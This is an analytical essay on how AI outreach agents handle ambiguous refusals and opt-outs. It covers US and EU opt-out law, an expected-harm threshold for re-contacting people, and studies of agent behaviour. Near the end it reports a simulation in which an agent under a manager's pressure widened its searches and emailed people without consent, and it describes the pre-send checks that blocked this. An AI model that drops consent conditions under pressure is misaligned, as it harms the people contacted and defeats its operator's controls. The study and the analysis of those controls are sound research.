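The wording of the FCC draft would let a company run a capable language model and still accept only the seven expressions. The exception depends on whether the caller has named and disclosed one of the permitted methods, not on whether its software could have recognized something else.

The FCC made the exception mainly to spare companies the cost of having people read unusual replies. That reason is much weaker for an agent that already reads every reply to decide what to send next, since it could recognise most plain refusals at almost no extra cost. A company whose agent answers "Please leave me alone" with a better offer can hardly claim that the reply was too difficult to process.

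A separate part of the regulation, which the FCC revised in 2024, requires telemarketers to record a residential subscriber's do-not-call request and comply within ten business days. It doesn't require the person to use a particular word or method, and the September draft left it unchanged. A telemarketer might therefore be free to ignore "Don't contact me again" as a withdrawal of consent, yet still have to honour it as a do-not-call request. The courts would have to decide how the two provisions fit together.

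State law and private contracts may also require more. According to a National Law Review (2026) article on the limits of the order, the TCPA generally allows states to set stricter rules for telemarketing within their borders. Many contracts with text-messaging companies also incorporate principles from CTIA, the US wireless industry's trade association, that call for senders to act on opt-outs written in plain language. A business that names a website as its only opt-out method under the TCPA may therefore still have to honour a texted "stop" to satisfy state law or its carrier.

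Courts may also disagree with the FCC. Pierce Atwood's *FCC 'Deletes' TCPA Regulations Following Supreme Court and Eleventh Circuit Rulings* describes *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson*, in which the US Supreme Court held six to three in June 2025 that district courts need not defer to the FCC's interpretation of the TCPA. If a company ignored a person's plain refusal, she could sue without first getting the FCC's order overturned, and argue that the TCPA itself lets her withdraw consent in ordinary words. Legal 500's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules For Informational Calls, Seeks Comment On Further Changes*, published on 13 November 2026, mentions no court challenge to the order.

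An agent's own records could hurt the company in such a case, because if the agent logged a reply as "wants no further contact" and then sent another message, the company couldn't easily argue that it had misunderstood. The safer policy is to honour every refusal the system recognises, and to make sure it always honours the standard expressions. That also avoids the problem Kitzinger and Frith identified, in which someone ignores a refusal because it wasn't in the approved words.

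A filter that accepts only the exact reply "stop" will miss "Please stop texting me". One that looks for the word anywhere will wrongly unsubscribe someone who writes "I'll stop by your stand at noon". A language model should be able to tell these two messages apart, which is another reason to let it read the whole reply.

### How much does "stop" cover?

The 2024 rules included a "revoke all" requirement. If a customer replied "stop" to a payment reminder, her bank would have had to end every automated call and text that needed her consent, including fraud alerts and appointment reminders. The FCC postponed this requirement twice, and it never took effect, according to another National Law Review (2026) article.

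The 2026 order replaces it with different rules for informational and marketing messages. If someone opts out in response to an informational message, the caller need only stop that category. If the opt-out responds to marketing, the caller must stop all its automated marketing calls and texts. Neither opt-out automatically ends the other kind of message, as Kelley Drye's *FCC Revises TCPA Consent Revocation Rules* (2026) explains.

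If a dental patient replies "stop" to a plain appointment reminder, the practice may still text her about an unpaid bill. If she replies "stop" to an offer of tooth whitening, the practice must end all its automated marketing to her but may still remind her of appointments. The rule defines an informational message as one with no advertising, so adding the whitening offer to a reminder would turn the reminder into marketing. An agent that writes each text from scratch could add such an offer by accident.

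Callers also have some freedom to decide what counts as a category, because the order gives examples, such as payment reminders, fraud alerts and power-cut notices, but no definition. A company could define its categories so narrowly that "stop" barely reduced the number of texts. If "reminders one week before" and "reminders one day before" were separate categories, the patient would have to refuse twice to end what she probably sees as one series. The *National Law Review* article advises callers to choose categories that they can defend and that reflect what the consumer clearly intended.

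The FCC justified the narrower rule by arguing that "revoke all" often went further than people wanted. In its draft, it cites a survey, submitted by the American Bankers Association, in which 62% of respondents worried that "revoke all" would make their bank stop every message, including fraud alerts. This is weak evidence of what people mean by "stop", because they can worry about losing fraud alerts without having considered that question. Consumer groups' support for the rule counts for more, since they usually want stricter limits on callers. But they wanted callers to offer a way to end all contact at once, and the FCC only asks for comments in the order on whether to require one.

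The FCC's 2024 rules also let a sender ask what a person meant. If she had consented to several kinds of text and replied "stop", the sender could ask in one confirmation text which kinds she was refusing. The text couldn't contain marketing or try to change her mind. If she didn't reply, the sender had to treat her silence as a refusal of all automated calls and texts that required her consent. If she replied "stop" again, the sender couldn't ask a second time.

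Capital One had asked for this arrangement because banks send many kinds of message, and consumer groups agreed on condition that all of them would stop if the person didn't reply. Someone who wanted only fraud alerts could ask for them, and someone who wanted no more messages didn't have to write again.

It is now less certain whether senders may legally ask about the scope of an opt-out. The September draft still allowed a confirmation text but deleted the sentence that allowed a question about scope. According to the National Law Review, the FCC is now asking for comments on whether to let senders ask which category a person meant. Senders therefore shouldn't assume that they will still have express permission to ask once the new rules take effect. A text that only confirms the opt-out remains acceptable, and the FCC will presume that the person's earlier consent covers it if it arrives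 within five minutes.

Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FCC Updates TCPA Consent Revocation Rules, Seeks Comment On Further Changes* (2026) reports that the FCC is also asking whether its 2024 default of treating silence after such a question as a refusal of everything goes against what customers want. Some people who ignore the question probably still want fraud alerts. But they have just asked for fewer messages, and a sender that needs an answer before it will stop makes them refuse twice. The 2024 default was better for marketing and for approaches from strangers, where a person loses little if the sender stops more messages than they wanted stopped. The case for continuing to send messages is stronger for fraud alerts.

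An outreach agent working by email can often avoid guessing how much an unsubscribe click refuses. After the researcher clicks, she can read on a web page that the organiser won't email her again, and follow a link if she still wants a particular kind of message. If she closes the page without using the link, the organiser should send her no more emails of any kind.

### Which opt-outs expire?

Some telephone opt-outs have a time limit. Under the FCC's telemarketing rules, a company must honour a do-not-call request made directly to it for five years. Virginia requires businesses to honour a reply of "STOP" or "UNSUBSCRIBE" to a sales text for at least ten, according to the National Law Review. The FCC's rules on withdrawing consent set no end date, so a caller that needs consent must get it again before resuming. (National do-not-call registries are a separate system, because they cover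 sellers the person has never contacted.)

A time limit makes some sense for phone numbers, which often change hands, but less for a work email address, which normally belongs to the same person until it closes. In either case, the end of a legal duty doesn't show that the person has changed her mind, so an agent shouldn't plan to contact her again as soon as the five years are up.

An opt-out under CAN-SPAM doesn't expire. The sender has ten business days to stop sending the person commercial email, and may start again only if she later gives express consent. The duty to stop applies to requests made through the mechanism in the email, so the law has long let senders come close to making that the only way to opt out. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, bars them from charging a fee, requiring a login or a reason, or asking for more than a reply email or a visit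 to a single web page.

European law gives people more freedom over how they refuse. Article 21 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, lets a person object at any time to the use of her personal data for direct marketing. She needn't give a reason or use a set form of words. The organisation must then stop using her data for that purpose on every channel, so it can't respond to an objection about email by sending a paper brochure. The right has no expiry date. The organisation may need to keep her address on a suppression list, a list of people it must not contact, so that it doesn't add her again by mistake.

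Regulation F, the US rule on debt collection, distinguishes more kinds of refusal. Every email or text from a debt collector must include a simple way to opt out of further electronic messages to that address or number. A person can also tell the collector not to use a particular medium at all, such as phone calls. If she writes that she refuses to pay or wants all contact to end, the collector must stop communicating with her about that debt, except to send a few notices, such as notice that it intends to take a specific legal step. None of these requests expires after a set time.

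Under the regulation, if a person has told the collector not to email her but later emails the collector herself, the collector may reply once by email. Her message doesn't cancel the earlier refusal. An outreach agent could sensibly do the same. If the researcher unsubscribes and later emails to ask who is speaking in June, the agent can answer her question without putting her back on the invitation list.

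| Rule | What one opt-out ends | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|
| FCC consent rules, informational message | At least that category of automated calls and texts from the caller | No set date; the caller needs new consent |
| FCC consent rules, marketing message | All the caller's automated marketing calls and texts | No set date; the caller needs new consent |
| FCC do-not-call request to one company | That company's telemarketing, and that of affiliates the person would expect it to cover | After five years |
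| Virginia, "STOP" or "UNSUBSCRIBE" reply | Sales texts from the sender | Not before ten years |
| CAN-SPAM | All the sender's commercial email, unless she chose particular types | No set date; she may opt in again |
| GDPR Article 21 | Use of her data for direct marketing on any channel | No set date; she may agree again |
| Regulation F | One address, one medium, or nearly all contact about a debt, depending on her request | No set date |

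### Which rules reach a single email from an agent?

CAN-SPAM covers email whose main purpose is to advertise or promote a commercial product or service, including single messages and email between businesses. An agent that offers a stranger a 20-dollar portrait, as Toby Walsh's correspondent did, is sending email the law covers if the recipient is in the United States. An agent that asks a scientist for data generally isn't. Recipients have little power to enforce the law themselves because only public authorities and internet providers can sue under it.

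The GDPR can also apply to a single email. It exempts purely personal or household activity, such as a person's agent inviting a friend to dinner, but it usually covers a university whose agent invites a speaker. If the invitation also promotes a conference that the researcher would have to pay to attend, she can object to it as direct marketing. If it only asks her to speak, she may still be able to object under Article 21. An organisation that relies on its own "legitimate interests" to use her address must consider an objection based on her particular situation, and must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, which the need to fill a slot in June is unlikely to provide. European rules on electronic communications are stricter about marketing email to individuals and generally require consent before the first message.

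Regulation F covers even a single email if a debt collector sends it to try to collect a debt. The TCPA doesn't cover email. Its consent rules probably don't apply to an agent that texts one person the user has chosen, because in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court limited the definition of an automatic dialling system to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. But the consent rules can apply to a single phone call if the agent speaks in an AI-generated voice, and Kelley Drye notes that telemarketing calls made this way must still include an automated way to opt out.

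These laws therefore barely regulate many of an outreach agent's messages, particularly requests for someone's time, data or advice in the United States. If the flood researcher works there and clicks "Unsubscribe" on an ordinary speaking invitation, CAN-SPAM probably doesn't oblige the organiser to do anything. But the organiser offered her the button, and she used it to end the emails. The agent should therefore stop writing to her indefinitely, about both June and next year's conference. That is a wider refusal than "Not now, I'm swamped", which left room for one invitation to a new event. If she clicked by mistake or thought the invitation was a newsletter, she can still write to the organiser.

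## What does it cost to misread an ambiguous no?

Even a careful reading of "Not now, I'm swamped" leaves some doubt, so an outreach agent has to decide which mistake it would rather risk. If it treats the reply as provisional, it may write again to a researcher who wanted the exchange to end, and if it treats the reply as firm, it may drop one who would have come in June. One mistake is usually worse than the other, and they affect different people.

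### Who pays for each mistake?

When an agent mistakes a firm refusal for a provisional one, the burden falls first on the recipient. She can read another email in seconds, but answering it takes longer because she has to refuse again and has already used her excuse. Since her polite refusal didn't end the contact, she may be blunter with the next stranger or stop replying to strangers at all, which also hurts senders who would have accepted a polite refusal.

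A person who gives in to a second email and says yes hasn't necessarily welcomed it. In *Altruism versus social pressure in charitable giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) describe an experiment in which fundraisers for two charities approached 7,668 households near Chicago. Some households got a flyer the day before, telling them when the fundraiser would visit. Other households got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed. The flyers reduced the share of households that opened the door by 9% to 25%. The version with the box reduced giving by 28% to 42%. The drop was concentrated in gifts under $10, while larger gifts rose slightly.

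Many of the small donors apparently gave to avoid an awkward moment on the doorstep. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that about half of all donors would have preferred no visit, because they would rather have given less or nothing, yet the charity's accounts would show all their gifts as successes.

Their full paper, *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (2012), estimates the cost of saying no to a fundraiser at $3.80 for the local charity and $1.40 for one from another state. So people may find it harder to refuse a cause they know and respect. A user may think the flood conference is worthwhile, but that doesn't necessarily make a second request less of a burden. The pressure is probably weaker by email, since DellaVigna and colleagues expect their findings to explain less about letters than about visits or phone calls. But an invitation that names the researcher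 and asks for an answer puts more pressure on the recipient than a charity's bulk letter.

The user's reputation may suffer later. In Damgaard and Gravert's study of a Danish charity, some people who had unsubscribed kept giving through other channels, such as text messages and bank transfers, but they gave much less than before. That loss came long after the email that led them to unsubscribe. A conference organiser could similarly lose goodwill later if the researcher tells colleagues about the pestering.

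Mistaking a provisional no for a firm one mostly harms the user, who ends up with an empty slot or a less suitable speaker. The researcher may also lose a fee or an audience for her work, and she may never find out that the organiser would have asked again.

People who ask for favours seem prone to overestimating how likely one refusal is to lead to another. Newark and colleagues had 178 adults imagine a refused favour followed by a second request of similar size, then rate how the refusal would affect the second answer, from 1 (a yes is more likely) to 7 (a no is more likely). Those who imagined asking averaged 4.33, meaning they expected the refusal to count slightly against them. Those who imagined being asked averaged 2.96, meaning they thought it would make them more willing. These were imagined favours, but an agent that copied the askers' pessimism would probably give up on some willing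 people.

If the agent mistakes the researcher's provisional no for a firm one, she can often correct the mistake by writing to the organiser. If it mistakes a firm no for a provisional one, she can't undo the mistake because she has already received the email.

### When is another attempt worth the risk?

A short calculation shows how these costs affect the decision. Let s be the chance that the researcher's no is provisional. Let B be the gain from another attempt if it is, and C the harm if it isn't. Another attempt then has an expected gain of sB and an expected harm of (1 − s)C. The agent should write again only if the gain is larger, which means only if

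s > C / (B + C)

Suppose B is 1 and C is 4, so that bothering someone who meant no does four times as much harm as reaching a willing speaker does good. The threshold is then 4/5, so the agent should write only if it is more than 80% sure that her refusal was provisional.

B should include the researcher's gain as well as the organiser's, and count only the improvement over the next best option. If another flood researcher could give an equally good talk, B is close to zero and the agent has almost no reason to risk a second email, even if her reply sounds hopeful.

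The formula so far assumes that the exchange is lost unless the agent writes. But a researcher whose refusal was provisional might come back unprompted. If the chance of that is r, another attempt adds only B(1 − r), and the threshold rises to

C / (C + B(1 − r))

If half of the willing people would come back without being asked again, r is 0.5 and the threshold in the example rises from 0.8 to about 0.89. The table shows how the threshold changes with C and r when B is 1.

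| Harm if she meant no (C) | Nobody returns unprompted (r = 0) | Half return (r = 0.5) | Nine in ten return (r = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Eric Horvitz derived this kind of threshold in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to put meetings in the calendar. He assigned a value to each of four outcomes, depending on whether the user wanted help and whether the program acted. The program should act once the probability that the user wants help is high enough for acting to have the greater expected value. Horvitz noted that the threshold should change with circumstances. If the user is concentrating hard on something else, an unwanted interruption does more harm, so the program needs to be surer before it acts.

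When a user answered LookOut's offer with "not now", the program withdrew exactly as it did for "no" or "go away". This made sense because the user could call the program back by clicking an icon that was always on the screen. In the terms used above, r was high, so the program lost little by leaving.

An outreach agent can tell the researcher how to reach the organiser, though it can't give her an icon. The one-line thank-you that leaves the next move to her raises r. A higher r makes a second attempt harder to justify and reduces the loss from stopping if her refusal was provisional.

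With LookOut, the same person received the help and suffered the interruptions, so Horvitz could let users set the values themselves. An outreach agent's user gets most of B, but the recipient bears most of C and has no say in the settings.

### What happens across a thousand replies?

Suppose an agent has 1,000 ambiguous refusals, of which 30% are provisional, and writes to everyone again because it can't tell which are which. The 300 provisional refusals produce a gain of 1 each, or 300 in total. If the sender counts only the harm to itself, say 0.25 for each of the 700 people who meant no, it subtracts 175 and records a net gain of 125. If it counts the full harm of 4 each, it subtracts 2,800 and records a net loss of 2,500.

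The sender and the recipients disagree here even though they accept the same formula and the same 30%. If the harm is 0.25, the threshold is 0.2, which 30% exceeds. If the harm is 4, the threshold is 0.8, and 30% falls short. Nobody knows that the true harm is 4, but with s at 0.3 and B at 1, the second round of emails does more harm than good if the harm is above about 0.43.

The sender's apparent net gain may also not be real. If half of the 300 willing people would have returned unprompted, the emails gained only 150, and the sender came out 25 behind even by its own narrow measure. A sender that credits every later acceptance to its latest email wouldn't notice the loss.

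Damgaard and Gravert's estimates from real people show the same conflict. They put the cost of a reminder to each person who didn't give at about 13 times what the charity gained per person reminded. In the published version of the study, they calculate that ignoring the hidden costs overstates the effect on donors' welfare tenfold.

AI makes this conflict worse because it lowers the sender's cost without making an unwanted email any less annoying. If that cost falls from 0.25 to 0.01, a sender that ignores the recipient's annoyance will write again whenever it sees more than a 1% chance that the refusal was provisional. Such a sender can gain from sending more emails even when few people reply. Belkins, a company that sells outreach, measured replies to more than 7.5 million unsolicited sales emails in 2025. The Next Web's *AI is turning B2B outreach into a tragedy of the commons*, written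 from inside Belkins, reports that the reply rate fell from 0.50% in the first half of the year to 0.40% in the second. The article argues that sending more messages doesn't create more attention, though it acknowledges that the figures don't prove AI caused the fall.

A shared model also repeats the same mistake for every organiser who uses it, whereas organisers reading their own email would make different mistakes, some too hopeful and others too cautious. Suppose an operator's agent handles 5,000 replies a month that contain "I'll think about it", and 30% of them are provisional. If the model puts the chance that each one is provisional at 85%, every reply will clear the threshold of 0.8 and the agent will write to all 5,000 people, including 3,500 who meant no. Each organiser would see only a few of those replies, so none would notice a pattern.

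The operator could correct the error for everyone at once, which is an advantage over a thousand separate organisers. But it has to find the error first, and its records include the people who agree after a second email but miss most of those the email annoyed, who just ignore it. A model that learns from these records will tend to become more persistent. The operator also can't find the refusals it wrongly read as firm without contacting people it had decided to leave alone.

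More data about recipients may not help much. Forrester's *Agentic Prospecting*, a sceptical analysis of sales agents, argues that signs of interest such as web visits are too weak to justify contacting customers automatically. Whether a company will buy depends on its budget and internal politics, which outsiders can't observe. Agents that act on such signs therefore send some people irrelevant messages and miss opportunities with others. The researcher's calendar and her opinion of the organiser are just as hard to observe.

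### Would it help to ask what she meant?

An agent that can't interpret a reply could ask, "Do you mean not in June, or not at all?" Doctors face a similar choice when they are unsure of a diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, test between the two, and treat without testing above the higher one. Horvitz gave LookOut the same three options, with a question to the user in place of the test.

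The two thresholds are easy to calculate for a refusal. Let d be the harm that the question does to someone who meant no, and let a be the share of B that it secures from someone whose refusal was provisional. Some willing people won't answer, so a is less than 1. If the agent treats silence as a no, asking is better than leaving her alone when

s > d / (d + aB)

and sending a new invitation is better than asking when

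s > (C − d) / (C − d + B(1 − a))

If B is still 1 and C is still 4, and d is 1 and a is 0.6, the agent should ask when s is between about 0.63 and 0.88 and leave her alone when s is lower. For the 1,000 replies above, where s is 0.3, asking everyone would cause a net loss of 520. That is better than the loss of 2,500 from inviting everyone again, but worse than doing nothing.

The result depends on d, which an agent can easily underestimate. A question is another email, and it asks the researcher to say outright what she had politely avoided saying. That may be more awkward for her than a repeated invitation, which she could ignore. If d rises to 3, there is no range of s in which asking is the best choice, because asking beats silence only when s is above 0.83, and a new invitation is better at those values.

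In *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent* (2019), the philosopher Renée Jorgensen Bolinger argues that anyone who relies on another person's consent should look for firmer evidence when a mistake would do serious harm, mostly to that person. Someone who thinks an acquaintance is flirting, for example, can't treat this as consent to intimacy when it would be easy to ask. The argument gives an outreach agent less reason to ask, because its question would be an unrequested email, just like a second invitation, while the question in Bolinger's example is a much smaller intrusion than the act it might prevent. Bolinger also allows people to respond to unclear evidence by assuming that the other person hasn't consented, which an agent can do without sending another email.

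The clarifying text that the FCC's 2024 rules allow is easier to defend, because the customer probably still wanted some of her bank's messages, and the question only added a line to a confirmation text that the bank could send anyway. An outreach agent can similarly add an offer to its thank-you email: "I won't write again about June. If you'd like to hear about next year's conference, just reply." The recipient can ignore this without leaving a question unanswered.

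### When is caution the worse mistake?

Treating an ambiguous no as final is a good working rule for most sales offers and invitations, because the gain is modest and other people can usually supply what the user wants. But the rule depends on the typical sizes of B and C, so it may not hold in cases where they are very different.

Suppose the researcher once told an online shop, "No more emails, thanks." The shop now learns that the harness on a child seat she bought may come undone. If the warning would do her 100 units of good and an unwanted email 4 units of harm, the threshold falls to 4/104, or about 0.04. She also can't come back on her own to ask about a danger she doesn't know of, so r is close to zero. Wrongly reading her no as firm would hurt her and her child far more than the shop. The shop should send the warning and, if it hears nothing, try again by another route.

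She was also probably refusing advertisements, not this message. Few people who say "no more emails" mean to include a warning about a dangerous product. US rules on automated calls have included a milder version of this distinction. The FCC explained in 2025 that a caller that had lost someone's consent could still make certain informational calls that never required consent, unless that person had refused in reply to one of them.

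Reports of security flaws can matter to people outside the conversation. Suppose a user finds that a clinic's website exposes patients' records, and the receptionist mistakes the agent's report for a sales pitch and replies "Not interested." If the agent gave up, the patients would suffer most of the harm. The agent should stop emailing the receptionist and look for whoever is responsible for the clinic's computer systems, then send that person a report they can understand without having to write back.

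Senders can also abuse this exception. The agents that wrote to Bruce Schneier presented their emails as security findings, and any seller can describe a product as protection against some danger. A real warning gives the recipient what she needs to protect herself, without requiring a purchase or a meeting. If the shop adds a discount on a new child seat, it is using the warning to advertise to someone who has refused advertisements.

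Legal notices are different because the sender may have a duty to give them even if the recipient doesn't want them. A tenant who tells her landlord to stop writing could lose her home if she never hears about a court date. This is why even US debt collectors may send a few such notices after a person has told them to stop. The duty only justifies delivering the notice in the way the law requires, not a series of friendly reminders from an agent, which might not count as legal notice.

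Concern for someone's welfare is the hardest of these cases. If a friend writes "I'm fine, just leave me alone" after a week of despairing messages, she could die if the agent respects her refusal. But an abusive man may also claim to be worried about his former partner, and another message from him could terrify her. With B and C both at 100, the threshold is 0.5, so high stakes don't automatically favour contact. An agent usually can't tell which situation it is in, so it should stop writing to her and tell the user what she said. If her life may be in danger, it should also direct the user to emergency services or a crisis line, who can check on her without giving the user another chance to reach her.

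### Should the user's gain count at all?

Some people will object to the whole calculation because it lets a large enough gain outweigh the researcher's refusal. Suppose the organiser is desperate and B rises to 40 while C stays at 4. The threshold drops to about 0.09, and the agent may write again even if there is a 90% chance that she meant no. Her refusal therefore counts for less the more the organiser wants her to come. But the decision was hers, and his need doesn't give him any authority over her time.

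This objection draws on a common view of consent. Healey (2022), in *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, observes that philosophers most often explain the power to consent by its role in promoting and protecting a person's autonomy, her control over her own life. If a refusal protects that control, an agent that overrides it for a larger total benefit misunderstands the refusal's purpose.

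An example from Bolinger strengthens the objection. A nurse hands a doctor a signed consent form and says he saw the patient sign it. There has been a mix-up, and the patient never agreed to the operation. The doctor had excellent evidence and isn't to blame, but she still wrongs the patient by operating and owes the patient compensation. By the same reasoning, an agent could estimate s perfectly, clear the threshold and still wrong the person it contacts.

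The objection is convincing when the refusal is clear. After "please don't write again", an agent shouldn't weigh her wish against the value of having a speaker in June. Even a clear refusal has exceptions, though. Bolinger accepts that someone may take another person's mug without permission if this is necessary to save a life and only mildly inconveniences the owner. By that reasoning, an agent could still send the child-seat warning, but not another request to fill an empty conference slot.

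The objection is harder to apply when the refusal is unclear. An agent that accepted no risk of overriding someone's wishes could never write again, even after being told "ask me after March", because the person might have said that only to be polite. Bolinger's account of consent offers a way to avoid this result. She argues that a person can give permission through what she communicates, whatever she privately intends, if two conditions hold. People in her community must generally know what the words or act convey, and she must be able to avoid them without undue burden if she doesn't mean them.

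"Ask me after March" meets both conditions, because everyone knows what it means and the researcher could easily have left it out. If she didn't mean it, she is partly responsible for the email she gets in April. "I'm swamped" meets neither condition. People don't generally take it as permission to ask again, and avoiding it would often mean giving the blunt no that most people find rude. Silence also fails, because she could avoid it only by answering every stranger who writes to her.

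One weakness of this argument is that Bolinger is discussing acts that need permission, such as surgery or borrowing a car, and most people don't think a stranger needs permission to send one polite email. A second email after an ambiguous reply matters much less than an operation, so some weighing of consequences seems reasonable. An agent can keep the organiser's desperation out of that weighing by capping B at what a willing speaker would ordinarily gain from the invitation, so that a user can't lower the threshold just by wanting something more.

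If the agent still mistakes a firm refusal for a provisional one and writes to the researcher again, apologizing would mean sending her yet another email. Unless she has written to complain, the best way to make amends is to record her refusal as firm and leave her alone.

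## What do today's agents do with a refusal, and what makes it hold?

Recording a refusal protects the recipient only if the agent recognises the refusal and the record stops the next email. Researchers have mostly tested these two steps separately, in situations that differ from outreach. Their results suggest that either step can fail, but ordinary software can fix the second much more easily than the first.

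### Can a model recognise a refusal that isn't literal?

Published tests of this skill are scarce. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) tested language models on taarof, the Persian courtesy code under which a first refusal may be only a ritual. Each of its 450 role-play scenarios, which native speakers checked, gave the setting, the two people's roles and an opening line, and the model had to answer in character. In 70% of the scenarios, Persian custom called for taarof, as when a boss offers an employee coffee and the employee should decline at first. In the rest, taarof would be out of place. For example, if an employee brings a traditional drink to a meeting, a refusal from the chief executive could seem disrespectful.

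GPT-4 judged whether each answer matched the expected behaviour, and agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50. The researchers also gave 30 of the scenarios to 33 people, 11 from each of three groups.

| Who answered | Correct where custom called for taarof | Correct where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
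| Five language models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who didn't know taarof, but they did much better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% in scenarios that called for taarof, so it had learned a good deal about the custom that an English prompt didn't bring out. This is a problem for an agent writing in English to an Iranian researcher, because it can't tell from the language whether she is following Persian or English manners.

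A polite agent may still misunderstand people. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's answers as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the model's answers fitted Persian custom where taarof was expected. Llama 3 improved after the researchers trained it on examples of good and bad answers.

These results are only indirect evidence about outreach. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Only about a quarter of the scenarios tested whether a model could recognise taarof in someone else's words, and none tested whether a "no" was final. A model could also improve its score by learning to insist, which is bad behaviour in an agent that asks strangers for their time. The Duluth classifier is more recent, but it was tested on political interviews, where it mislabelled some politicians' clear non-replies as ambivalent.

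A better test would start with real written refusals. Researchers could privately ask the people who wrote them what they meant and whether they would have welcomed being contacted again, then compare those answers with predictions from models and human readers. The human readers matter because some replies may be impossible for anyone to interpret, and an agent shouldn't get credit for a confident guess about those.

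### What happens when a manager wants more recipients?

Even an agent that can identify the people it shouldn't contact may write to them under pressure. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 invented contact records. An agent had to send quarterly performance updates, but it could lawfully send them only to existing clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main version of the data, 14 people met all three conditions.

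A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people. The manager never told the agent to ignore a condition or named a group to add. In the strongest message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day" and told the agent to use what was in the system. The agent's standing instructions listed the three conditions in some runs, and in others described only its role of helping with client communications and quarterly reporting.

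When the instructions omitted the conditions, the agent wrote to ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs. When the conditions were stated, the agent breached them in 2 of 15 runs after three messages from the manager and in 4 of 15 after six, according to the full results in the appendix. The fair comparison is 4 against 13, since the runs with unstated conditions also used six messages. The results table gives the figure of 4, but the abstract gives the figure of 2 while mentioning six requests.

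Stating the conditions therefore made a large difference, but the remaining risk would add up over time. If an agent had a 4 in 15 chance of a breach in each quarterly mailing, and the mailings were independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 71%.

The agent's searches went wrong more often than its emails. In every run with stated conditions and at least three complaints, the agent made at least one search that dropped a condition, and these searches returned up to 213 ineligible people. In most of those runs, the agent emailed none of the ineligible people. Voroshilov calls these searches "query drift" and emails to ineligible people "action drift", and argues that counting only emails hides how close the agent came to breaking the law.

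An agent might have an innocent reason to search widely, such as looking at the full list to explain to its manager why so few people qualify. In many runs, the agent did argue back, and in one it told the manager that "the size of the database is not the relevant measure". But once the agent has assembled the ineligible contacts, only its own judgment prevents it from emailing them, and the manager keeps asking.

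Voroshilov also claims that the agent drops whichever condition is easiest to drop, regardless of its legal importance. His figures don't fully support this. In the main data, ignoring investor status would have expanded the list from 14 people to 94, and ignoring consent would have expanded it to 140, yet the agent ignored investor status and kept the consent condition. In another version of the data, ignoring investor status produced only 19 people, and the agent dropped consent in all 15 runs. The agent may have given consent some weight until respecting it left almost nobody to write to. An agent might treat recorded refusals the same way when a user has few other candidates.

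### What the asset manager study doesn't show about refusals

Missing consent differs from a refusal such as the flood researcher's "please don't write again", because someone whose consent field is blank may never have been asked. The consent field in Voroshilov's data could contain "yes", "no", a note about verbal consent or nothing. His results don't separate people marked "no" from the others, so they can't show how often the agent wrote to someone who had refused.

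In the largest run, the agent wrote to 220 people, of whom 131, or 60%, lacked consent. According to the abstract, 94% of recipients had no demonstrable consent, but that figure counts everyone who was ineligible for any reason, including people who had consented but weren't professional investors.

Nobody in the simulation answered the emails either, so the agent never had to interpret a reply such as "Not now, I'm swamped". It could read each person's status in a database field, which is easier.

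The paper's subtitle attributes compliance to the way firms deploy agents rather than to the model's capability, but almost all the runs used the same model, DeepSeek's chat model. Voroshilov reproduced the failure with GPT-4o in two runs, both of which hit a length limit before finishing. He also wrote the manager's messages, scored the results himself and has a commercial interest in AI governance advice. The study is good evidence that this failure can happen, but not of how often it does.

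### Which controls stopped the emails?

Voroshilov then added four controls to the runs whose instructions had left out the conditions. The first repeated the authorised purpose to the agent at every turn. The second made the search tool reject any search outside that purpose. The third logged what the agent was allowed to do and what it did, and the fourth checked each email against the authorised purpose just before it went out.

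| Controls in place | Runs with a widened search | Blocked attempts per run | Runs that reached ineligible people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | – | 13 of 15 |
| Conditions stated once, in the standing instructions | 15 of 15 | – | 4 of 15 |
| Log and check before sending | 15 of 15 | 2 to 12 | 0 of 15 |
| Purpose at every turn, log and check before sending | 11 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |
| All four | 0 of 15 | 0 | 0 of 15 |

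Voroshilov's conclusion that each control is sufficient on its own goes beyond his evidence. He tested only two partial combinations, never tested the search limit alone, and acknowledges that the log changed no behaviour. When the conditions were stated once, breaches still occurred in 4 of 15 runs. Repeating the purpose at every turn may work better, since the agent in those runs never tried to send an email that the check had to block. But with 15 runs in each group, the difference could be chance.

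The check before sending has the strongest evidence. When it was used with only the log, the agent kept widening its searches and tried to write to ineligible people in every run. The check stopped every attempt because it didn't depend on the agent's judgment.

The check hindered the agent when it hadn't been told what it was supposed to do. The agent took 38 to 51 steps, compared with 19 to 25 under all four controls, and in two runs it reached nobody, not even the 14 eligible clients. An outreach agent therefore needs to know about a refusal as well as being unable to override it. Otherwise it may waste time on people it can't contact and neglect those it can.

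### What does "no" change in an agent's code?

Four of the twelve open-source agent projects whose code Feng and colleagues inspected handle a refusal in quite different ways.

| Program | What a refusal changes | What the change depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Leon, an assistant | It makes similar suggestions less often and waits longer between them | Code, once a model has judged that the reply is a refusal |
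| N.E.K.O, a companion | It waits longer before the next invitation to play a game | Code |
| GAIA, an assistant | It should not repeat the offer | The model following an instruction in its prompt |
| Miru, a companion | Its notes on the relationship include how the person responded | How the model interprets those notes later |

Leon's rule lasts, but Leon creates it only if the model recognises the refusal, so a polite no misread as "maybe later" produces no rule.

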